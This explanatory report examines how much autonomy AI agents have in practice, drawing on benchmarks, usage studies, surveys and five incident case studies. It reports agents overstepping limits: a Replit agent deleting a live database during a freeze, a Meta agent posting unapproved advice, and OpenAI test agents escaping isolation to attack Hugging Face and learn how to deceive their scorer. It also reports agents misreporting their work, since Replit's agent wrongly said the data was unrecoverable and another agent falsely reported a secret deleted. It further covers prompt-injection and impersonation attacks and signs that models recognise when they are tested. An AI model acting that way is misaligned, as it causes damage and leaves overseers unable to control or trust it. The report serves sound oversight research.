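Agents also did damage while trying to help. A researcher asked Ash to delete an email that contained a secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher pressed it and confirmed the request twice, Ash reset its email setup, lost access to the account and reported that the secret was gone. The owner could still read the email on the provider's website. A tool that could only delete single emails would have been safer than leaving the agent to find its own method with unrestricted commands.

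Many attacks failed. One agent rejected instructions hidden in an encoded message or an image, fake system commands, and more than 14 attempts using invented administrator tags. Most of these were recognizable as attacks. Many of the successful attacks resembled normal office requests, such as an urgent message from a colleague, a message from an owner on a new channel, or a shared set of rules. A model's ability to recognize attacks is therefore a weak substitute for access checks, because a competent attacker will try to make requests look ordinary.

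Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often any attack works. Several people tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The setup also lacked limits that a careful company would impose, and the attackers were experts with plenty of time. The study shows that these failures can happen in connected agents, but not how common they would be in a well-run accounts department.

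Newer models may also resist better. OpenAI reports failure rates of 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra on its own set of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior. Adding an automatic reviewer to Sol reduced its rate to 4.3%, so a change to the harness achieved most of the reduction seen with the better model. These tests did not use a shared chat server, and nobody has published a repeat of "Agents of Chaos" with Astra.

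### What holds connected agents back

The same trials contain evidence that connecting an agent may give it less practical autonomy than the 36 paths suggest. The agents in "Agents of Chaos" needed a lot of human help to get started. People had to install missing software for them, and email was especially difficult to set up. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and even after repairs, the agents rarely used the scheduling features to pursue goals on their own. They mostly acted after a person messaged them, and they usually asked their owners for detailed instructions.

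Missing context is another obstacle. Shepard and Salimans wrote hints for each AutomationBench task that named the operations to use and gave clues about the details to enter without stating them. With the hints, even small models scored roughly 80% to 100%. The models could evidently carry out the steps once they knew where to look, so most of the difficulty lay in finding the right information and rules. An experienced employee already knows, for example, that exchange rates are in a certain spreadsheet and that only the newest row counts. A company could write that knowledge down for its agents, but much of it has probably never been recorded.

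Such failures have led many companies to tightly limit what agents can do on their own. Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of practitioners in which 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. They think these limits reflect what models could do at the time. If so, companies may relax them as models improve, and AutomationBench scores have risen quickly since then.

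Messy data makes an agent less useful but doesn't block its actions. An agent with an outdated exchange rate can still send executives the wrong figure. Messy data reduces the agent's autonomy only if people notice the errors and take back control, and errors are harder to notice when the agent reports success. Access rules limit the agent even if nobody notices a mistake. If its account can't issue credits, the ledger will reject any credit it tries to issue, even if it has misread an email or followed an injected instruction.

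AutomationBench can't test the effect of access limits, because its simulated applications require no login. In a real company, an agent might fail a task because it lacks access to a spreadsheet it needs. It might also look for another way in, such as asking a colleague for the file or using a browser where an employee is already signed in. The benchmark scores could therefore overstate how much work agents would finish under normal access rules, and they don't measure how agents respond to being denied access.

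Agents can be just as useful with narrower access. In a variation on the benchmark, Shepard and Salimans gave models ready-made Zapier tools instead of raw operations. When the models had only the tools each task required, rather than the full range to search through, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 12.8% to 14.3% and Haiku 4.5's from 2.0% to 3.8%. The gains are small, and someone had to know in advance which tools each task needed. The accounts department could work that out for invoice disputes, which all follow much the same course. It would be far harder for an assistant that takes any request from anyone in the company, which is also the kind most likely to have access to all six systems.

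## What records and surveys show about agents in use

In ordinary use, the people who run an agent choose its tasks and permissions, as researchers do in benchmarks and simulated companies, and also decide how closely to watch it. AI companies have records of what their customers' agents do, and researchers and statistical offices survey people about the agents they use. Some agents in the records work alone for most of an hour, while most teams in one survey of deployed agents had a person intervene within ten steps, so the two kinds of evidence appear at first to disagree.

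### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One is of sessions in Claude Code, which the company can follow from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' own agents made through Anthropic's API. The company can't reliably group those calls into sessions, so it studied them one at a time. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the material instead of reading it themselves.

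For Claude Code, the study measures how long each turn lasts, from when Claude starts work until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same.

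The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the mix of users changed as the user base doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If so, holiday projects may also have inflated the January peak, although the longest turns had begun to lengthen months earlier.

The length of a turn is only a rough guide to autonomy. The same work takes less time with a faster model or when an agent shares it with subordinate agents, and more time on a slow computer.

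### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

People gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. New users who approve every edit can reject a bad one when asked, so they rarely need to interrupt, while users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt to stop it. This is plausible, but the figures don't prove that experienced users watch closely. Anthropic acknowledges that they may interrupt more because they assign harder tasks. They also let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and the records don't show whether anyone was watching.

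These experienced users are also unusual. The study followed only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before it came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. Part of the rise in automatic approval may therefore reflect who kept using the agent rather than changes in any one person's behavior.

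How often people approve an agent's actions also depends on the product's settings. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless they chose otherwise. A classifier now reviews most actions by default, so a repeat of the study would probably find fewer human approvals even if nobody trusted the agent more.

On the API, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

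### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also limit its own autonomy by asking questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or explain a technical point | 32% |
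| To find out how a test went or what was failing | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | To take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The counts don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments. In the invoice dispute, an agent might ask how formal the letter should be and then credit the wrong amount without asking. A required approval would still stop the credit, because it doesn't depend on the model noticing its own uncertainty.

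### Safeguards and irreversible actions

Anthropic estimates that 80% of the API calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Both figures are probably too high. When the researchers checked the classifier by hand, it was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none. However, a customer may review the results later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

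Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. The share would be larger if whole jobs were counted instead of calls. If an agent makes 30 calls to settle a dispute and the last one emails the supplier, only 3% of its calls are irreversible, but the job still includes an irreversible action. Software engineering, which made up nearly half of the sample, also lowers the share, because coding agents make many small edits that a programmer can undo.

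Some of the riskiest calls were probably not real. Anthropic believes that many apparent data thefts were security tests, and it can't tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered ever took place.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from these records that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It offers three pieces of evidence. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so better models can't fully explain the growth. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

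The comparison with METR is the weakest of these, and Anthropic warns that the two numbers measure different things. METR's five hours is how long the task would take a person, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent worked. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 42 minutes, leaving no gap. METR's figure is also for a 50% success rate, and users may want better odds. At 80% success, Opus 4.5's horizon was only 27 minutes of human work.

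The steady growth has other possible causes. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which smooths out sudden jumps, and users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do. The company also improves Claude Code daily, so the harness may have become better at long jobs. Opus 4.5 came out during the months covered by the staff figures. If staff intervened less because the model had improved, the decline is not evidence that they had been holding it back.

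Users may also have good reasons for caution. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final version. People discard code for many reasons, including a change of mind, but these figures are a reason to doubt that longer unattended runs would have produced more usable work.

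*SWE-chat* also has some direct evidence of harm from giving agents more freedom. An automatic scanner checked the code added in each session and found 0.12 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when people wrote the code alone, 0.15 when they shared the work with an agent, and 0.47 when the agent wrote all of it. People who delegate everything may have less skill or less important projects, so the agent's freedom may not be the only cause. Still, the result suggests that some of the supervision was useful.

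Companies that sell AI also gain if customers believe they should delegate more to it. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make a similar argument.

A weak form of the overhang almost certainly exists, since many users could change a setting and the same model would do more without stopping. Testing the stronger claim, that the model would do the extra work well enough, requires a different kind of study. A company could randomly assign permission settings to users and compare the finished work, including mistakes that people found later.

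### Who makes the decisions in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 users, from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

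A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt on average. It took about eight actions per turn when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

Claude also did more per prompt when the user understood the task better, taking about five actions for novices and 12 for experts. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not of programming. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. The difference remained when comparing similar kinds of work of similar value.

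Experts also got better results. Novice sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions at the intermediate level and above. Verified success required both a judgment that the user had got what they wanted and hard evidence, such as passing tests. Part of what looks like cautious use may therefore come from vague instructions, because people who can't describe a correct result can delegate less, whatever the model can do.

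The work also shifted toward live systems. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. The share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%.

The study leaves out non-interactive use, where a program starts Claude Code and nobody is in the conversation. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. Because it has the least human involvement, the averages above probably understate how autonomously Claude Code works overall.

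### OpenAI's records of Codex

OpenAI published a similar study of Codex in June 2026. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 80.6% of a sample of individual users had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than 30 minutes, and 70.2% had made one that would take more than an hour.

These are shares of users, not of requests, so most jobs could still be short, like those in Claude Code. If every user made 100 requests, and each request had the same chance of being a job of more than an hour, only about 1.2% of requests would have to be that long for 70.2% of users to have made at least one. The figures are also rough. Virtualization Review (2026) points out that a model estimated the durations, that the sample included only people who let OpenAI train on their data, and that OpenAI calls the thresholds directional.

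Codex accounted for 63% of the text that outside organizations generated with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex, but only about 17% of their active users had used it. Agents write far more than chatbots do, so a minority of users can produce most of the output. Inside OpenAI, Codex accounted for 99.8% of the output. The company treats its employees' use as a preview of use elsewhere when cost, access and training are no longer obstacles, but these employees also know the product unusually well and have strong reasons to use it.

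Running several agents at once makes it harder to watch any of them. According to the blogger Buteau's summary of the study, 64% of individual users and 67% of users at organizations never ran more than one session at a time. Among OpenAI's employees, only 10.7% ran just one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once during the study week. On June 11, the median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, they ran for 71 hours, an average of about three agents running around the clock.

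Another OpenAI figure from the same month seems to contradict this. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that more than 60% of users had more than one Codex task running simultaneously at some point in the day. The two figures may cover different users or use different definitions of a task. Outsiders can't check because, as The Next Web notes, every statistic in the study comes from OpenAI, which profits from the product.

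### What agents' tools can reach

Stein studied tools that anyone can download, to avoid relying on one company's customers. The study found 177,436 such tools on 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, the share of downloads that went to action tools, which change something outside the model, rose from 27% to 65%. Among servers from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%.

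Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Counting these tools understates their importance, because an agent with a browser can use almost any website its user can. Tools for specific high-stakes actions remained less common. The main exception was finance, where the number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

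Software work accounted for 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. The download figure probably overstates its share of use, since technical tools made up about 80% of uses on Smithery, a registry that also records server use.

Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the servers and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. However, a download records the installation of a package, not a call to a tool. If an accounting server offers one tool that reads invoices and three that change them, each installation adds three uses of action tools to the total, even if the agent only ever reads invoices.

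Download counts can also miss use or overcount it. A coding agent that starts each job on a new virtual machine may install the same server every time. An employee who switches on a ready-made connector in a chat application may use it all year without adding a download. Stein therefore warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, rather than which ones companies use routinely.

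The downloads also do not measure autonomy. The rise from 27% to 65% is good evidence that developers are giving agents more ways to change things, but it does not show how often a person approves the changes.

### Teams that limit their agents on purpose

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) combined 20 case studies with an online survey of 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. The data were collected between April and November 2025. In 68% of the deployed systems, a person stepped in within ten steps, and in 47% after fewer than five.

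Only 60 teams answered that question. Even in a random sample of that size, the 68% could be off by about 12 percentage points in either direction, and this sample was not random because Pan and colleagues found respondents through events, an online course and professional networks. They studied systems that had reached users, so the results give little information about projects that failed.

In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, the team had laid out the sequence of work in advance. One agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It can decide how to do each step but can't change the order or the goal. Another agent investigates software failures and writes reports for engineers, but isn't allowed to change the live system. Only one team let its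 agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a sandbox with automatic checks.

The teams chose these limits mainly because they could not trust the agents to be right every time. Checking the agents' work was also slow. A programmer can run tests in minutes, but the insurance team learns of a mistake only when a patient's approval is late or someone loses money. As a result, 74% of the surveyed teams relied on people to evaluate the agent's work.

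This is a serious alternative to the idea of an overhang. A model may be able to do more than its permissions allow, but a team that can't quickly check its work has good reason to keep those permissions narrow. A better model would help only partly, because the team would still have to find out whether it was better at their particular job. Pan and colleagues think frequent human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice.

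The survey and the Claude Code records also differ less than they seem to. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, which is near the limit most of the surveyed teams reported, if "step" and "action" mean roughly the same thing. The 45-minute turns are exceptions in Claude Code too.

### How developers check the work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). They found that developers do much of their supervision before the agent starts, by writing standing instructions, listing things the agent must never delete, and drafting a plan with it. Developers also split large jobs into small ones that they can test separately.

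The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never read its reasoning as it appeared. When something went wrong partway through, their attempts to correct the agent often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. These findings are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that frequent interruptions are a sign of active monitoring. But these developers assigned small tasks that finished quickly, so they had less need to watch. Developers may watch longer jobs more closely, or they may leave them unwatched for longer.

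Developers did most of their checking at the end, and how much they checked depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system. Another, who was building prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild".

Many developers also took shortcuts when checking the agent's work. They checked its plan and assumed it had followed it, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the changes and the agent's summary. Some trusted the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answers more if they matched.

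An employee in accounts could use the same shortcuts. The plan is to "check the quantity, then issue any credit due", the ledger balances afterwards, and the summary lists the dispute as settled. All of this would be true even if the agent had read an email about the wrong shipment. The company would then have a record that a person reviewed the case, although nobody had checked which shipment the email was about.

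The study shows that "a person reviewed it" can mean anything from reading each line to glancing at a summary. Neither usage records nor a survey question about human involvement would capture that difference. The study can't show how common each habit is. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews predate many of the models used in the field's current products.

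Developers also use written instructions to limit what agents do. *Programming by Chat* (2026), which analyzed 11,579 sessions in code editors, found developers telling agents to analyze code without changing it, or to stop and ask if they hit an error. Unlike permissions, these instructions reduce autonomy only if the model follows them.

### How many businesses use agents

There are few official statistics on agents, because most business surveys don't separate them from other AI. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does. It surveyed 3,500 businesses by telephone between February and May 2025 and found that 16% used some form of AI. Of those, 7% used agentic AI, which is about 1% of all the businesses in the survey's scope.

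Among businesses that used any AI, 84% said people did at least some checking of its output, and only 2% said nobody did. These answers mostly concern text generators, not agents. The interviewers also spoke to whoever was responsible for technology, who may not know about agents that colleagues set up for themselves.

ONS, the UK's statistics office, found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. Its list of technologies includes large language models, at 18%, but has no separate entry for agents. Statistics Canada (2026) has a single category for "virtual agents or chat bots", so a shop with a simple chatbot and a bank with an agent that moves money would give the same answer. In the second quarter of 2026, 28.2% of AI-using businesses selected that category. These figures are now old.

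Even for AI in general, estimates of business use depend on the survey method. Federal Reserve (2026) figures for AI use among US businesses in late 2025 range from 18% to 78%. The lower figure counts every firm equally, while the higher one comes from a different survey that gives more weight to firms with more employees. Weighting alone can make a large difference. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms in one survey use AI, or 32% when weighted by employment.

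Companies that sell agents report much higher numbers. *88% of enterprises now use or test AI agents* (Steele, 2026) presents a survey of enterprise leaders by Zapier, whose products include agents. The survey came about 18 months after the UK government's, covered large companies, where adoption is higher, and counted those that were only testing an agent. The gap between 1% and 88% therefore can't be used to measure growth.

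### Why the pictures differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from their counting different things. Suppose an accounts department gives its agent 1,000 jobs in a month. In 990 of them, the agent makes four calls and an employee approves the result. In the other ten, it makes 1,000 calls and nobody approves anything. A survey about the usual job would find close supervision, because an employee approves the result in 99% of jobs. A sample of calls would find mostly unsupervised work, because 10,000 of the 13,960 calls, or 72%, come from the ten long jobs. If ten of the department's 20 employees each assigned one of those jobs, a survey of users would find that half had delegated a long task.

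All three results would be correct, but they measure different things. The survey would help a manager who wants to know how employees normally work. The sample of calls would be more useful for estimating how many unsupervised changes reach the ledger. The share of users would show how widely delegating long jobs has spread, even if each person does it only once.

Programmers can test code and restore earlier versions, so they can safely give an agent more freedom than an insurer can. Usage data from coding products are therefore a poor guide to how much autonomy agents have in accounts departments. Pan and colleagues collected their answers in 2025, so the limits they recorded may be out of date.

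Companies also choose which of their figures to publish. Anthropic reported both a rise to 45 minutes in one turn in 1,000 and a median that stayed at 45 seconds, but the rise attracts more attention. Independent data in *SWE-chat* offer a partial check, and they also show that most interactions with Claude Code were short. Outsiders still depend on the companies for the full records. In a pilot earlier in 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies of how people use Claude, but the groups worked with aggregate data from the company's analysis tool.

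## Incidents involving agents with access to real systems

Incident reports trace serious failures from start to finish, which usage records seldom do, although those records cover millions of ordinary runs. Each report covers a single event, however, and usually comes from a company involved in it. In five cases from July 2025 to October 2026, agents, or people using them, did harm in real systems. One factor seems to have mattered most in each case: the agent's tools, its persistence towards a goal, its permissions, or its connection to other systems.

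### A deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs programs from plain-language descriptions, deleted the records in an application's live database, including entries on about 1,200 executives. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using the agent to build the application. He had told it to change nothing more without permission, but it could still run commands on the database.

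Lemkin discovered the loss while working with the agent. He relied on it for advice on the repair too, and it wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Replit's restore function recovered the data.

Permissions mattered most in this incident because the freeze was only text in the conversation, and neither the harness nor the database enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. Removing the agent's database tool would also have protected the live records, but a coding agent needs that tool for much of its work.

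### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In September 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to attack 30 organizations and achieved a "handful of successful intrusions", according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. The agent did what its users wanted. They told it to find weaknesses in the targets' systems, break in and collect data, but hid the real purpose from the model. The agent could use the group's hacking software on any system that the software could reach. Anthropic, which reported the campaign in November, noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, closed the accounts as it found them and warned the targets.

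Anthropic reported that 80% to 90% of the operations ran without human intervention. This figure is a share of operations, so it can be high even if people make every decision about whom to target. In this campaign, the human operators still chose the targets and approved the main escalations, at perhaps four to six points in each attack by Anthropic's estimate.

Tools mattered most, because with a text-only model the operators would have had to carry out each step themselves, which would have limited how many targets they could attack at once. The agent's unreliability held the operators back and gave the victims some protection. It sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, so someone had to check its results.

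### An unapproved answer at Meta

*A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (Bonifield, 2026) describes an incident in which an agent's only action was to post a message. A Meta engineer had asked the internal agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum, and the agent published its answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta staff had access to company and user data they were not authorized to see. Meta classed the incident at its second-highest level of severity and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

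Meta's spokesperson argued that the agent did nothing except answer a question, that the answer was labeled as automated, and that further checks by the employee would have prevented the incident. Even if all of this is true, posting on a company forum can cause harm, because colleagues may act on the message and some of them have far more access than the agent. In this case, the agent didn't need permission to change who could see the data, because a person with that permission made the change.

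The lack of an approval step therefore mattered most. If the harness had held the post until the engineer approved it, the engineer could have corrected the answer or kept it private. An approval step would not have helped if the engineer had believed the answer and approved the post, which can happen with wrong advice from any source.

### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

The largest of the five cases by number of agents began in July 2026 as an OpenAI test of several models' hacking ability. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but the isolation failed. Agents reached one another, the internet and the systems of Hugging Face,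 a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

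Hugging Face's analysis found roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Some accounts describe a longer attack because they start counting earlier. The blogger Dubach notes that Hugging Face dates the first action it recovered to July 9, but the agents entered its production systems on July 11 and lost access on July 13.

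The agents were trying to pass the test, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Many news reports described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could produce the flag for any task within hours of finding one another. The agents had concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The attack did not improve the agents' scores.

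Persistence towards a goal mattered most. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join the board. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, carried out most of the attack. During its training, it had sometimes earned rewards for probing the systems around a task when the expected tools didn't work.

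The agents' written reasoning shows that some identified the attack as outside their task and continued anyway. One agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, treating that message as if it were a person's approval. Some agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase quickly joined in.

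Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on July 16. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on July 20 it found evidence that they were responsible.

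Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed earlier opportunities to act. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On June 27, staff traced another alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI now says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be generous, because the company has worked on detecting these behaviors since the incident. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and in June they let the run continue.

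### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole cryptocurrency worth about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's own AI tools. On October 20, they used the tool from one engineer's compromised machine to take over two more employee computers. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, identifies it only as an internal AI tool and doesn't describe what it was normally used for.

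The theft followed on October 29. Binance noticed it nine days after the hackers had used the AI tool, when an internal alert flagged large transfers. The hackers were still taking funds nearly four hours after the first transfer, according to *Binance*, a Reuters story published by The Jerusalem Post, although the company froze about $2.85 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation.

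Of the four factors, the tool's connection to other systems probably mattered most. It gave the hackers access that the first engineer's computer might not have. The joint government guidance had described this danger of inherited permissions in May. Binance later rebuilt the tool and its access controls. There is no evidence in these accounts that the tool pursued a goal of its own, or that it needed a capable model to be useful to the hackers. An ordinary administration program with the same connections might have been just as useful.

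### The test OpenAI built afterwards

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

Astra is also better at hacking than Sol, with a success rate of 42.4% on ExploitGym compared with 30.3%, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why it stayed within its limits. The comparison is good evidence that a developer can train a more capable model to stay within its limits in this kind of situation, and that gains in ability and persistence don't necessarily make such incidents more likely.

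The result doesn't show how Astra would behave in other situations. OpenAI designed the test around a failure it had just investigated and was training its models to avoid. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also pointed to its findings on evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model recognizes when it is being tested. Such a model may behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

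Sol's results depended heavily on the test. On impossible hacking tasks, it went beyond its target almost half the time. In another OpenAI test, which measures attempts to get around the company's restrictions, its failure rate was only 0.29%. A company that had seen only the 0.29% figure would have had little reason to expect the hacking result.

A model that has no failures in 300 independent attempts could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. At a 1% rate, about 200 of every 20,000 agents would go out of bounds, and a single agent's request for help was enough to start the message board.

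Independent evaluators got less favorable results for Astra than OpenAI did in its scope test. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, they found that the model created fake identities and tried to compromise open-source software in simulations. Socket sells protection against such attacks, but OpenAI's own system card also reports these findings. The evaluators used different tasks from OpenAI's, so both results can be correct.

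### Were these ordinary security failures?

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the only new thing about the Binance theft was that the victim had an AI tool for the hackers to use. Otherwise, he says, the hackers used familiar methods, such as deceiving employees and exploiting an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," Segal said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so it has an interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but Binance's own account supports his argument.

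OpenAI partly agrees. It concludes in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that limited access, separated systems and strong authentication remain as vital as ever. Conventional precautions could have prevented or limited the harm in all five cases, but they are less useful for explaining why the agents acted as they did.

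| Case | Conventional precaution | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Keep the agent away from the live database | Why the agent ran a destructive command during a freeze |
| Espionage | Better defenses at the targets | How a few operators could delegate so much of the work |
| Meta | Approval before posting, and a check before changing access | Why the agent posted an answer nobody had asked it to publish |
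| Hugging Face | Stronger isolation, and a prompt response to early alerts | Why agents attacked a company that was not part of their task |
| Binance | Narrower access for the AI tool and for engineers | Very little |

The argument is strongest for Binance, where people planned the theft and chose the target, and weakest for Hugging Face. Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why they broke into another company to learn how they would be graded, which a person taking an impossible exam would not normally do. A full explanation must also include how OpenAI trained the models and what it rewarded.

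The number of agents also changes how much an ordinary weakness matters. Suppose a system has a weakness that any one attacker has a 1% chance of finding. A single person would probably miss it. If 700 agents search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.99<sup>700</sup> ≈ 99.9%.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their discoveries, so one success could help hundreds of them. The figure is only an illustration, because the agents didn't search independently and real weaknesses vary in difficulty. But it shows why controls that have worked for years against human attackers may not stop large groups of agents.

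The ordinary explanation is still more useful to a company deciding what to do. The accounts department can't retrain the model, but it can narrow the agent's permissions, which limits the damage whatever the cause.

### What a case report can establish

According to the Irish Examiner, the International AI Safety Report, an annual review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February 2026 that agents could not yet act autonomously for long enough to make loss-of-control scenarios real. Five months later, in a well-documented case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company for days without a person directing them, which showed that sustained autonomous action is possible.

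A case report can also trace a chain of causes that would be lost in averages. At Meta, an engineer's request led to an unapproved post, a colleague trusted the post, and data was exposed as a result. Breaking any link in this chain would probably have prevented the harm. But a report can't prove how much each link contributed, because the events happened only once. The rankings of factors for these five cases are therefore judgments about what would have happened without each factor.

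After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the surrounding software and standing instructions used in OpenAI's commercial products. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, but they qualify the conclusion that persistence mattered most in the incident, because changes outside the model could remove nearly all of the behavior.

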